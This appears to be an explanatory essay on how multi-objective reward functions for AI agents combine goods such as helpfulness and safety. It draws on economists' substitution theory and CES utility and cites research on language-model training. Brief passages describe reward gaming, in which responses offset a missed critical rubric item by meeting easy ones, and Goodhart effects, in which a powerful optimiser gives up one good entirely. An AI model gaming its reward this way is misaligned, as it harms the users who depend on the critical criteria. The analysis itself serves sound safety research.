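# How substitutable should an AI agent's reward function treat human goods?

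## What a summed reward assumes about human goods

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) define it in the standard way, as a function that takes the state of the environment and the agent's action and returns one real number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward over a whole run. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the actions are the words it produces, and the reward is often a single score for the finished answer.

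A single number is an awkward way to score an AI agent when people want several things from it. They want a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and a delivery robot to be quick and avoid hitting people. In economics, a good is anything people value having more of, including friendship and safety as well as bread. A designer who wants an agent to promote several goods has to decide how to combine their amounts into one score. Usually the designer multiplies each amount by a fixed weight and adds the results, which makes the reward a linear sum.

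The training of language models on human feedback has many examples. Annotators compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and its output then serves as the score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a reward model that had learned from rankings of helpfulness alone. To this they added a set of safety features. Each feature is a probability, derived from another language model's judgements, that the answer has some property, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals:

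total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here each φ is one of those probabilities, and each w is a weight the researchers fitted to ranked examples. They used 20 features for requests the chatbot should flatly refuse.

Another common arrangement is to have a separate reward model for each aim. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses separately trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness and varies the weight between them to trace out the trade-off. The rule for combining the two aims matters because they can conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on both aims together often did worse than models trained on one, and they identified neurons that promote one behaviour while often suppressing the other.

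Linear sums are "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives in sequential decision problems, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, likewise describe summing or averaging as the default in rubric training, where a judge model grades each answer against a checklist. But for GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness score by the safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero got no reward however helpful it was (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Adding rewards together also does not always let the agent trade one aim for another. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added unweighted terms for reasoning, general quality and consistent language, but each general query received either a helpfulness score or a safety score,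 so extra helpfulness could not make up for lost safety within a single answer.

### Indifference curves and exchange rates

Nearly everyone wants free time and spending money. *Doing the best you can*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes the preferences of a character called Karim, who considers the following combinations of the two equally good. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

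| Free time (hours) | Spending (€) | What the next hour is worth to Karim (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540 | 94 |
| 16 | 446 | 70 |
| 17 | 376 | 53 |
| 18 | 323 | 41 |
| 19 | 282 | 32 |
| 20 | 250 | |

The line through these six points is an indifference curve, the set of all combinations of goods that a person ranks as equally good. The last column approximates the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a small unit of another. Karim needs €94 to feel no worse off when he drops from 16 free hours to 15, but only €32 when he drops from 20 to 19. His rate falls along the curve because time becomes plentiful and money becomes scarce, so the curve bows in towards the corner of the graph where both goods are zero. The numbers are a teaching example, but economists ordinarily assume this shape.

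A linear sum has a different shape. Suppose the reward is R = ax + by, where x is hours, y is euros, and a and b are the weights. All combinations with the same score k satisfy

y = k/b − (a/b)x

which is a straight line with slope −a/b. The marginal rate of substitution is a/b at every point on it, whether y is 500 or 5.

Karim's numbers show that a summed reward overrates lopsided combinations of goods. Suppose a designer questions him at the top of the table, learns that an hour is worth €94 to him, and writes a reward that gives 94 points per free hour and one point per euro. The first two rows of the table then both score 1,950, as they should. But 20 hours with €70 also scores 1,950, although Karim would want €250 with that much free time. So does about 20 hours and 45 minutes of free time with no money at all. A designer who questions him at the bottom of the table learns a rate of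 €32 instead. That reward scores 15 hours with €410 the same as 20 hours with €250, although Karim would want €540 with only 15 hours. The same error occurs with any indifference curve that bows inwards, because a straight line fitted to one stretch of the curve runs below it on either side.

Giving the more important good a heavier weight changes the rate at which other goods can make up for its loss, but that rate stays constant however little of it is left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls the weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and format scores the simplest option and warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in it. The guide also gives safety double weight because harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. With that weighting, two points of helpfulness make up for one lost point of safety, whether safety is nearly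 perfect or almost gone.

The weights a designer sets may differ from the weights that take effect. Fan and colleagues measured how much a judge model's score rises when an answer truly meets a criterion. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the rise averaged about 22 points on the raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Two criteria with equal weights can therefore have quite different effects on the reward, which still trades one for the other at a constant rate, but not a rate that anyone chose.

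The problem is familiar to people who train language models with checklist rewards. The standard formula adds the weights of the items an answer satisfies and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a medical checklist has one critical item, "mentions the dangerous drug interaction", with weight 5, and five easy items about tone and layout with weight 1 each. An answer that satisfies all five easy items but omits the interaction scores 0.5, and so does an answer that only mentions the interaction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which a response makes up for the reward it lost on a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also criticizes weighted sums for treating all gains as "mutually compensatory", and sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential item.

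### Perfect substitutes and pairs of shoes

Economists call goods perfect substitutes if the rate at which a person would trade one for the other never changes. The goods need not be equally valuable. Macmillan's *The Curvature of Indifference Curves*, a textbook chapter, describes a shopper who wants four small bags of tortilla chips in return for one large bag. The bags are perfect substitutes because she wants four whether her cupboard is full or nearly empty.

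Shoes are the usual example of the opposite case, perfect complements, which are useful only in fixed proportions. In Macmillan's *Indifference Curves for Perfect Complements*, a consumer with two left shoes and two right shoes gains nothing from one more shoe, only from another pair, so the indifference curves are L-shaped. A linear sum that gives one point per shoe would score ten right shoes (10 points) above four complete pairs (8 points). Most goods lie somewhere between chips and shoes. Economists measure how substitutable two goods are by their elasticity of substitution, which can take any value from one extreme to the other in a family of formulas known as CES.

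Some AI textbooks use "substitutes" and "complements" differently from economists. According to artint.info's *Preferences and Utility*, additive utility assumes that there are no substitutes or complements. In that usage, two things are complements when having one raises the value the other adds, like a flight and a hotel room for the same day, and substitutes when having one lowers it, like two outings on the same day. In a linear sum, each extra unit of a good adds the same amount whatever else a person has, so the goods are neither substitutes nor complements in this sense. The exchange rate between them is therefore also fixed, which makes them perfect substitutes in the economist's sense.

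A summed reward can have curved indifference curves. The reward √x + √y is a sum of terms that do not interact, yet its marginal rate of substitution is √(y/x), so an extra unit of x makes up for less and less of y as y runs short. Indifference curves are straight when the reward puts a fixed weight on each amount. Shi and Knox (2026) recount in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that Ng and Russell allowed for this in their 2000 defence of linear rewards, since the terms being added can themselves be curved. A designer can therefore still use a sum, provided that somebody has thought about the shape of each term.

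In their working paper *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) apply the economists' terms to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. They cite earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, which had already argued for giving agents several objectives. The paper describes small tests in which an agent moves around a grid, and in one of them the agent has to collect both gold and silver. Pihlakas and Pyykkö give the two metals bowed indifference curves like Karim's, and they write that naive linear summation would be adequate only if the goods were perfect substitutes. They also raise the possibility of perfect complements, like the left and right shoes, though the November 2025 version still marks that case "currently not implemented". They suggest that balancing several objectives also mitigates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to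 stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it.

The sum remains the default partly because it is simple, with one weight to set per good. Shi and Knox add that linear rewards are easy to interpret. The sum also works with standard algorithms. This is because a problem with several rewards and fixed weights is equivalent to an ordinary problem with one summed reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out.

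### Fitting people and restraining agents

Whether Pihlakas and Pyykkö's objection matters in practice depends on two easily confused questions. The first is how readily people give up some of one good for more of another, and whether that rate changes as a good runs short. Purchases, surveys and choice experiments provide evidence on this. The second is which rule for combining goods does the least damage when a powerful agent optimises for it, given that the designer will have got some of the weights and measurements wrong.

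A reward function that describes people's preferences well can still be risky to give a strong optimiser. If commuters trade a cheaper ticket against a shorter journey at a nearly constant rate, a linear sum describes their preferences well. But a small error in that rate could lead the agent to give up one of the two goods entirely, because the sum values the last unit of a good no more than the first. A rule that scores an outcome by its scarcest good guards against this, but it would misdescribe how people value most of what they buy, and an agent following it would turn down trades that people would welcome. Some designers might accept that drawback for goods that nobody can restore once they are gone.

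## The elasticity of substitution and the CES family

The elasticity of substitution, which economists write σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio in which someone chooses two goods when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If tea becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to coffee, and a shopper's ratio of coffee to tea then rises by 2 per cent, σ is 2. As a formula:

σ = − d ln(x₁/x₂) / d ln(p₁/p₂)

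Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts chosen, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and ln is the natural logarithm. A small change in the logarithm of a number is approximately the percentage change in that number. The minus sign makes σ positive, since people buy relatively less of a good when its relative price rises.

The elasticity σ can also be calculated without prices. A sensible buyer chooses a combination of goods at which the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio, for a reason given below, so that rate can replace p₁/p₂ in the formula. Karim, a textbook character who values both free time and spending money, provides an example. At about 15.5 free hours, he has €31.80 for each free hour and would want €94 to give one up. At about 19.5 free hours, he has €13.60 for each and would want only €32. The ratio of money to time falls by 57 per cent and the marginal rate of substitution by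 66 per cent. Their logarithms fall by 0.85 and 1.08 respectively, so σ is about 0.85/1.08, or 0.8.

Because σ compares percentage changes, it doesn't depend on units. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) makes this point about elasticities generally. Karim's σ would be the same if he counted his free time in minutes and his money in dollars. People often describe σ as the curvature of the indifference curve. *Elasticities of Substitution*, a handbook chapter, accepts the intuition but calls the word technically incorrect, partly because mathematical curvature does depend on units. The chapter traces the concept to John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932) and notes that Joan Robinson formulated it independently. Both were interested in production, where the two "goods" are usually labour and machinery.

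### One formula for the whole range

Karim's σ is not quite constant. Calculated one step at a time along his curve, it drifts from about 0.83 down to 0.73 as his free time grows. The usual formula for utility (the number that stands for how much someone values a combination of goods) ignores such drift and holds σ fixed everywhere. For this reason economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

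U = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + a_n x_n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The x's are amounts of goods and the a's are positive weights that add up to one. The exponent ρ (rho) determines σ. To see how, take the extra utility from a little more of good 1, which is a₁x₁^(ρ−1) times U^(1−ρ), and divide it by the same expression for good 2. The factor U^(1−ρ) cancels, which leaves

marginal rate of substitution = (a₁/a₂) × (x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1)

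When the ratio x₁/x₂ rises by 1 per cent, this rate falls by (1 − ρ) per cent. The elasticity is the same relation read the other way round, as the change in the ratio for each 1 per cent change in the rate, and so

σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When someone has equal amounts of both goods, the weights alone set the exchange rate between them, which is a₁/a₂. The exponent determines how quickly that rate changes as the amounts become unequal.

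Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the formula into general use in a 1961 paper on labour and capital. As Bergstrom reports, they proved that a production function has the same constant σ between every pair of inputs only if it takes this form or the Cobb-Douglas form, which is its limit at ρ = 0. Before that, economists had mostly fixed σ before looking at any data. Solow (1964), in *Capital, Labor, and Income in Manufacturing*, recalled that about the only production functions in empirical use had elasticities of zero or one. A designer who writes a linear sum makes the same kind of assumption, with σ at infinity. (Solow gave ρ the opposite sign, so that σ = 1/(1 + ρ), and readers of the older literature have to check which convention an author follows.)

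Others had written down the formula before the four economists did. According to *Elasticities of Substitution*, mathematicians already knew it as a kind of average, Abram Bergson had derived it for consumers' utility in 1936, and Solow had used it in an earlier paper on economic growth. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats this history as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery.

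### The three special cases

At ρ = 1, both exponents in the formula equal one, and it becomes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, a linear sum. The denominator in σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is zero, so σ is infinite and the goods are perfect substitutes.

At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down, because it contains 1/0, but it has a limit. Bergstrom finds it by taking logarithms:

ln U = ln(a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_n x_n^ρ) / ρ

As ρ shrinks towards zero, every x^ρ approaches 1. The weights add up to one, so the top of the fraction approaches ln 1, which is zero, and the bottom approaches zero as well. L'Hôpital's rule allows one to replace the top and the bottom with their derivatives with respect to ρ. The derivative of the bottom is 1, and that of the top approaches a₁ ln x₁ + … + a_n ln x_n. Undoing the logarithm gives

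U = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × x_n^a_n

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, a weighted geometric mean, and its σ is 1.

For the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, call the smallest of the amounts m and take it outside the brackets:

U = m × (a₁(x₁/m)^ρ + … + a_n(x_n/m)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Every ratio inside the brackets is at least 1. As ρ goes to negative infinity, the ratios above 1, raised to the power ρ, approach zero, while the scarcest good's ratio stays at 1. The bracket therefore approaches the weight of the scarcest good, which is between 0 and 1. The outer exponent 1/ρ approaches zero, and any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so utility approaches m, the amount of the scarcest good. In this limit, σ is 0 and the goods are perfect complements.

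The weights drop out in this last case, so if people need goods in proportions other than one to one, the designer has to divide each amount by the quantity required before taking the minimum. Datar and Merluzzi (2025), in *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities*, do this for wireless networks. One of their services needs 2 processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 10 megahertz of radio bandwidth for each unit it delivers at a local site, so a third processor alone would add nothing.

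CES functions are all weighted averages of the amounts, but they differ in how strongly the low amounts affect the result. Bergstrom uses the amounts 1, 4 and 16 in a student exercise. With equal weights, the linear case gives their ordinary average, 7, Cobb-Douglas gives 4, σ = 0.5 gives about 2.3, and the Leontief minimum gives 1. If the three amounts were equal, all these rules would give the same answer, so σ matters only when the amounts differ, and it matters more the further apart they are.

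When ρ is above 1, the indifference curves bow outwards, and a person with such preferences would rather have a lot of one good than a mixture. A designer who adds up the squares of several scores has written a reward of this kind, perhaps without meaning to.

Doubling every good doubles U in all these cases. Rutherford (1995), in *Notes prepared for GAMS General Equilibrium Workshop*, recommends this scaling because a percentage change in utility then corresponds to an equal percentage change in income. A choice that lowers U by 10 per cent does the same harm as taking away a tenth of the budget.

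### Spending a budget of 100

Suppose someone has 100 to spend on two goods with prices of 1 and 2, and gives them equal weights. The budget and prices don't have to be in money. For example, a household robot might have 100 minutes available and need 1 minute to produce each unit of the first good and 2 minutes to produce each unit of the second.

Giving up one unit of good 2 frees enough money for two units of good 1. A buyer who would be content with one unit in exchange gains from the swap, and goes on swapping. As good 2 gets scarcer the buyer wants more for each further unit, until the amount wanted is exactly two and nothing more is to be gained. The marginal rate of substitution then equals the price ratio. Setting the CES expression for that rate equal to p₁/p₂ and rearranging gives the demand rule:

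x₁/x₂ = (a₁p₂ / a₂p₁)^σ

With equal weights and these prices, the ratio is 2^σ. At σ = 2, the buyer takes four units of good 1 for each unit of good 2. Each such set costs 4 + 2 = 6, so the budget buys 16.7 sets, or 66.7 units of good 1 and 16.7 of good 2. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| σ | ρ | Good 1 (price 1) | Good 2 (price 2) | Spent on good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
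| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 41.4 | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| 0 (Leontief) | −∞ | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The buyers purchase very different amounts of the same two equally weighted goods. Only the linear buyer buys none of good 2, which economists call a corner solution. For more than two goods, *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (Du, 2018) gives an explicit formula in which the amount of each good is proportional to its (a/p)^σ, scaled so that total spending equals the budget.

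When the price of good 2 doubles from 2 to 4, a buyer with σ = 2 cuts purchases of it from 16.7 units to 5, and spending on it falls from 33.3 to 20. At σ = 1, the buyer halves the quantity from 25 to 12.5 and still spends 50. At σ = 0.5, the quantity falls only from 29.3 to 16.7, so spending rises from 58.6 to 66.7. (The two extreme cases behave differently, and the next section covers them.) So when a good gets harder to obtain, the buyer spends less on it if σ is above 1 and more if σ is below 1. Growiec and Muck, writing about labour and capital, use the standard terms, which are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

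The exponent in the demand rule applies to the weights as well as the prices. If a designer overestimates a₁/a₂ by 10 per cent, the agent's ratio of good 1 to good 2 will be too high by about 5 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 21 per cent at σ = 2. At σ = 20 it will be nearly seven times what it should be. So the more substitutable a reward function makes two goods, the more precisely the designer needs to know their relative importance.

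### Essential goods and the threshold at σ = 1

A good is essential if no amount of the others can make up for its complete loss. Under CES utility, whether goods are essential depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1.

If σ is above 1, then ρ is positive, and a good whose amount is zero adds nothing to the sum inside the brackets, but the other terms can still grow without limit. At σ = 2 with equal weights, a person with none of good 2 has a utility of a quarter of x₁, so 200 units of good 1 alone give a utility of 50, the same as 50 units of each good.

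At σ = 1 the goods are multiplied together, so utility is zero if either good is zero. When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, so the term for a good grows without bound as the amount of that good approaches zero, and the negative outer exponent then brings utility to zero. In both cases, a person who has lost all of one good has the lowest possible utility, however much of the other remains.

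The threshold also affects partial losses. Suppose someone starts with 50 of each good and loses some of good 2. The next table gives the total amount of good 1 this person would need to be as well off as before.

| σ | Good 2 falls to 40 | To 25 | To 10 | To 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 60 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 83.6 | 120.6 | 200 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 100 | 250 | No amount |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | No amount | No amount | No amount |
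| 0 | No amount | No amount | No amount | No amount |

At σ = 1, enough of good 1 can make up for any loss of good 2 short of total loss. If only one unit of good 2 is left, 2,500 units of good 1 are enough. Below 1, the amount of the scarce good limits utility. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, utility is 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂). If x₂ is stuck at 10, then 100 units of good 1 give a utility of 18.2 and 1,000 units give 19.8, but no quantity brings it to 20. A person with these preferences who starts with equal amounts of both goods and loses half of one cannot be fully compensated with any amount of the other, which is a strong claim about people to derive from an elasticity that looks moderate.

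The first column of the table shows why σ is hard to learn from everyday choices. After a loss of a fifth, the answers for every σ from 0.5 upwards lie between 60 and 67. People who give almost the same answers about small trades may therefore disagree completely about large ones. Karim's σ of 0.8 would make free time essential to him, but it comes from choices between 15 and 20 hours of free time a day, so we can infer little from it about what he would accept for having none.

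Values of σ just above and just below the threshold of 1 differ noticeably only in extreme outcomes. At σ = 1.1, it takes 102,400 units of good 1 alone to match 50 units of each good. At σ = 0.9 with 10 units of good 2, utility stays below 5,120 however much of good 1 is added. A shopper would never notice the difference, but it might matter to an agent that can produce one good in enormous quantities, because at σ = 1.1 the agent would accept the complete loss of the other good in exchange for enough of the first.

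*Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual weighted sum of objectives with Cobb-Douglas, Leontief or CES functions, and tests the method on choosing investment portfolios for return, risk and sustainability. The method sets a reference level for each objective and counts only improvements on it. The paper calls a function a barrier if it takes the same minimum value whenever any improvement is zero, and a higher value everywhere else. A barrier therefore treats every objective as an essential good. The Cobb-Douglas function is a barrier, so an algorithm that starts with some improvement on every objective can then ignore the reference levels, because reaching one would reduce the function to its minimum. A reward designer could use the same method, but would also have to decide where to put zero for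 each good. The function would protect the last unit above that level, which need not be the last unit of the good.

### A sum that ranks outcomes as CES does

A designer who wants to keep a summed reward can give it any value of σ by bending each term:

R = a₁x₁^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + a₂x₂^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + …

Economists call each of these terms a power utility. The number γ (gamma) measures how fast the value of an extra unit declines as the amount grows. At γ = 0 that value does not decline, and R is the linear sum. At γ = 1 the expression is undefined, and the logarithm a ln x replaces it.

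Put ρ = 1 − γ. The sum then equals U^ρ/ρ, where U is the CES function with the same weights. This expression rises whenever U rises, and that is true for negative ρ as well, since U^ρ then falls but the division by a negative number reverses the direction. R and U therefore put all combinations of goods in the same order and have the same indifference curves. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), it follows that

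σ = 1/γ

The reward √x + √y from the previous section has γ = 0.5, so σ = 2. A sum of logarithms has σ = 1 and ranks outcomes as Cobb-Douglas does, and a sum of terms of the form −1/x has σ = 0.5. The last two rewards make every good essential even though they are plain sums, because each term falls to minus infinity as its good runs out. R and U are equivalent only in how they rank outcomes. They assign different numbers to those outcomes, which matters when an agent has to weigh probabilities or add up rewards over time.

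Bergson's 1936 result is the converse. As *Elasticities of Substitution* describes it, if utility is a sum of separate terms, and spending on each good is proportional to income at given prices, then the utility function must belong to the CES family. In the worked example, a buyer with 200 to spend instead of 100 would buy twice as much of both goods at any σ. Real households do not increase all their purchases in proportion as they grow richer, which is one reason to treat CES as an approximation. Another is that CES gives every pair of goods the same σ, so tea replaces coffee as easily as it replaces sleep. Putting one CES function inside another allows σ to differ between some pairs.

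### Marginal value near zero

Economists who model growth usually assume that the marginal value of an input goes to infinity as its amount approaches zero, and to zero as its amount grows without limit. These are the Inada conditions, which Ken-Ichi Inada set out in 1963. They are attractive because they rule out corner solutions.

Every power utility with γ above zero meets both conditions. The marginal value of a good is its weight times x^(−γ). With γ = 0.5 and a weight of one, the marginal value is 10 when x is 0.01 and 0.1 when x is 100.

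The CES function U ranks outcomes identically, but it satisfies both Inada conditions only at σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. With equal weights, the marginal value of good 1 never falls below a quarter at σ = 2, however much of it there is, and never exceeds 2 at σ = 0.5, however little there is. Barelli and Pessôa (2003) argued in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas* that any production function satisfying both conditions must come to resemble Cobb-Douglas at the extremes. In *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, Litina and Palivos (2008) repaired a step in the proof and confirmed the main result, but added that a function whose elasticity approaches one is not necessarily Cobb-Douglas.

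The two versions lead to the same purchases because purchases depend on the ratio of marginal values, which is the same in both. For any positive, finite σ, a good's marginal value relative to the others rises without limit as the good runs out. A buyer who can buy any fraction of a unit at an ordinary price will therefore always keep a little of everything, as the buyer with σ = 2 did in the worked example.

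The infinite slope of √x at zero does not make the goods essential, because √x itself is only zero there, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss. This matters when an agent must choose between whole plans and cannot adjust amounts gradually. Suppose one plan gives 50 units of each good and another gives 250 units of good 1 and none of good 2. An agent with σ = 2 scores the first plan at 50 and the second at 62.5, so it gives up good 2 entirely. With σ at 1 or below, the second plan scores zero.

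## What linear sums and minimum rules make an agent do

Of the five buyers with a budget of 100, only the one with a linear reward spent nothing on good 2. Each unit of money this buyer spends on good 1 adds a₁/p₁ to the reward, and each unit spent on good 2 adds a₂/p₂, regardless of how much the buyer has already bought. If a₁/p₁ is larger, moving money from good 2 to good 1 always raises the reward, so the buyer spends the whole budget on good 1. With ten goods and one budget, a linear buyer still buys only one good, barring exact ties. With a second constraint, such as a time limit, it buys at most two.

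Corner solutions also make a linear agent's choices unstable. With prices of 1 and 2, the buyer switches from good 1 to good 2 when the weight ratio a₂/a₁ passes 2. At a ratio of 1.99 it buys only good 1 (100 units), and at 2.01 it buys only good 2 (50 units). The same change in weights moves a buyer with σ = 2 from 1.01 units of good 1 per unit of good 2 to 0.99. A small change in price has the same effects.

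At a ratio of exactly 2, every way of spending the whole budget scores the same. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a tie. An agent can take one action that scores 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second, or another that scores 0.8 and 0.2. By choosing between them at random, it can reach any average on the straight line between the two. With equal weights, all these mixtures score the same, and with any other weights, one of the two actions alone scores highest. A designer who wants an average of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore can't choose weights that make the agent prefer that mixture to all the others.

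*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) shows a flip of this kind in a learning agent. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent has to move a box out of its way to reach a goal. It can push the box into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, or take a few more steps and leave the box movable. The researchers trained a linear-sum agent with nine scalings of its two objectives, speed and not getting the box stuck. Its average score during training was about −15 in seven of the settings and about 11 in the other two, where the penalty for a stuck box counted 100 times as much relative to speed as in the original task.

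The same geometry applies to agents that act over many steps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the long-run averages an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A linear reward always has an optimum at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. With a non-linear reward, the best point may lie in the middle of a face.

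### Outcomes that no weights reach

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which an agent cannot increase one good without reducing another. Suppose a household robot has one afternoon for cooking and weeding, and loses time whenever it cleans itself and changes tools. It has five plans:

| Meals cooked | Flower beds weeded | Linear sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Linear sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Minimum |
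|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All five plans are on the frontier, but the three mixed plans lie below the straight line between the two specialised ones, so the frontier curves inwards. No linear weights select a mixed plan. If the weights add up to one, the plan with four meals and four beds always scores 4, while the better of the two specialised plans scores at least 5. The other two mixed plans also always score less than the better specialised plan.

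An agent that maximizes either a Cobb-Douglas reward or the minimum chooses four meals and four beds. An agent whose reward is much closer to linear can make the same choice. Under CES with equal weights, it chooses this balanced plan for any σ below about 4.1.

Writers on multi-objective learning call such stretches of the frontier concave or non-convex, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) lists the failure to capture them as the standard weakness of weighted sums. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that in drug design, the frontier between properties such as binding strength and drug-likeness usually has this shape. A language model rewarded with the plain average of several property scores therefore tends to maximise one easy property and violate another.

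The robot could get around the problem by tossing a coin each afternoon to choose between the two specialised plans. It would then average five meals and five beds, which beats the balanced plan on both counts. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of positive linear weights, though often it ties with many others. This is not true in general for deterministic policies. Tossing a coin works well for a household that cares about its meals and flower beds over a whole summer. But if an agent makes a decision only once, it carries out one specialised plan or the other, and the average outcome never occurs.

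### When a linear sum is good enough

Any smooth preference is nearly linear for small changes. Suppose someone has Cobb-Douglas preferences with equal weights and 50 units of each of two goods. If this person loses 1 unit of good 2, they need 1.02 units of good 1 to make up for it, compared with 1 unit under a linear sum with equal weights. If they lose 5 units, they need 5.6 rather than 5, and the gap becomes wide only for much larger losses. So an agent that books meeting rooms or picks delivery routes could rank its options almost perfectly with a linear sum, if somebody measured the weights near the amounts people actually have.

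But small steps in one direction can add up to a large one. A designer who measured the weights again every few steps would in effect give the agent curved preferences. If the weights stay fixed, the approximation gets worse as the agent moves people further from where they started. The next section covers how bad the results can be.

A linear reward also leads an agent to provide a mixture of goods when each good gets harder to produce the more of it the agent makes, so that the feasible set bulges outwards. Suppose an agent can provide any amounts x and y with x² + y² = 100. Its reward is highest when the ratio x/y equals the ratio of the weights. Equal weights lead to 7.1 units of each good, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to 8.3 and 5.5. Even with weights of 10 to 1, the agent provides about one unit of the less important good. A 10 per cent error in the weight ratio changes the ratio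 of the goods by 10 per cent.

A related result by Luo and Pappas suggests that many flips are small. Neighbouring corners of their polytope correspond to policies that differ in exactly one state, so in a problem with thousands of states, a slight change in the weights will often change what the agent does in only one of them. The flip is still large if that state decides most of the outcome, like the one in which the agent pushes the box.

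Relying on an outward bulge is risky because the bulge depends on how goods are produced, which the designer doesn't control. If the agent finds a way to produce the thousandth unit of a good with as few resources as the first, the frontier straightens, and the same reward function that used to give a sensible mixture now gives a corner. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a technique.

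### Sums with curved terms

The most general defence of summed rewards is that their terms can be curved, as in the sums of power utilities that rank outcomes as CES functions do. One can go further and ask which preferences fit some sum of the form

u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_n(x_n)

where each term can have any shape. Economists call this an additive representation. The classic answer comes from Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1960.

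The central condition for an additive representation is independence. If two outcomes contain the same amount of some good, changing that amount equally in both must not change which outcome a person prefers. For example, someone who would rather have an extra hour of sleep than an extra €20 must keep that preference whether their garden is large or small. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) gives a general form of the theorem. If at least three goods matter to a person, and their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then those preferences can be represented by a sum of continuous terms, one for each good, exactly when they satisfy independence. The terms are unique except for their zero points and one common unit.

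With only two goods, independence requires only that someone who prefers more sleep to less does so at every level of income, and nearly everyone meets that requirement. Wakker therefore adds the Thomsen condition. In Karim's table, Karim finds 16 free hours with €446 as good as 19 hours with €282. Suppose he also finds 19 hours with €600 as good as 21 hours with €446. The condition then requires him to find 16 hours with €600 as good as 21 hours with €282. This must hold if his utility is a sum, because adding the equations for the first two comparisons cancels the terms for 19 hours and €446.

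Debreu considers a graph of two goods with vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves, and asks whether some transformation can turn each of the three families into parallel straight lines. If none can, a certain hexagon in the drawing fails to close. If one can, the preferences are linear in the transformed quantities, and a linear sum of those quantities is the right reward. The designer then has to find how far to stretch or compress each part of each axis. In Karim's case, the first few hours of free time might take up as much of the transformed axis as the next dozen.

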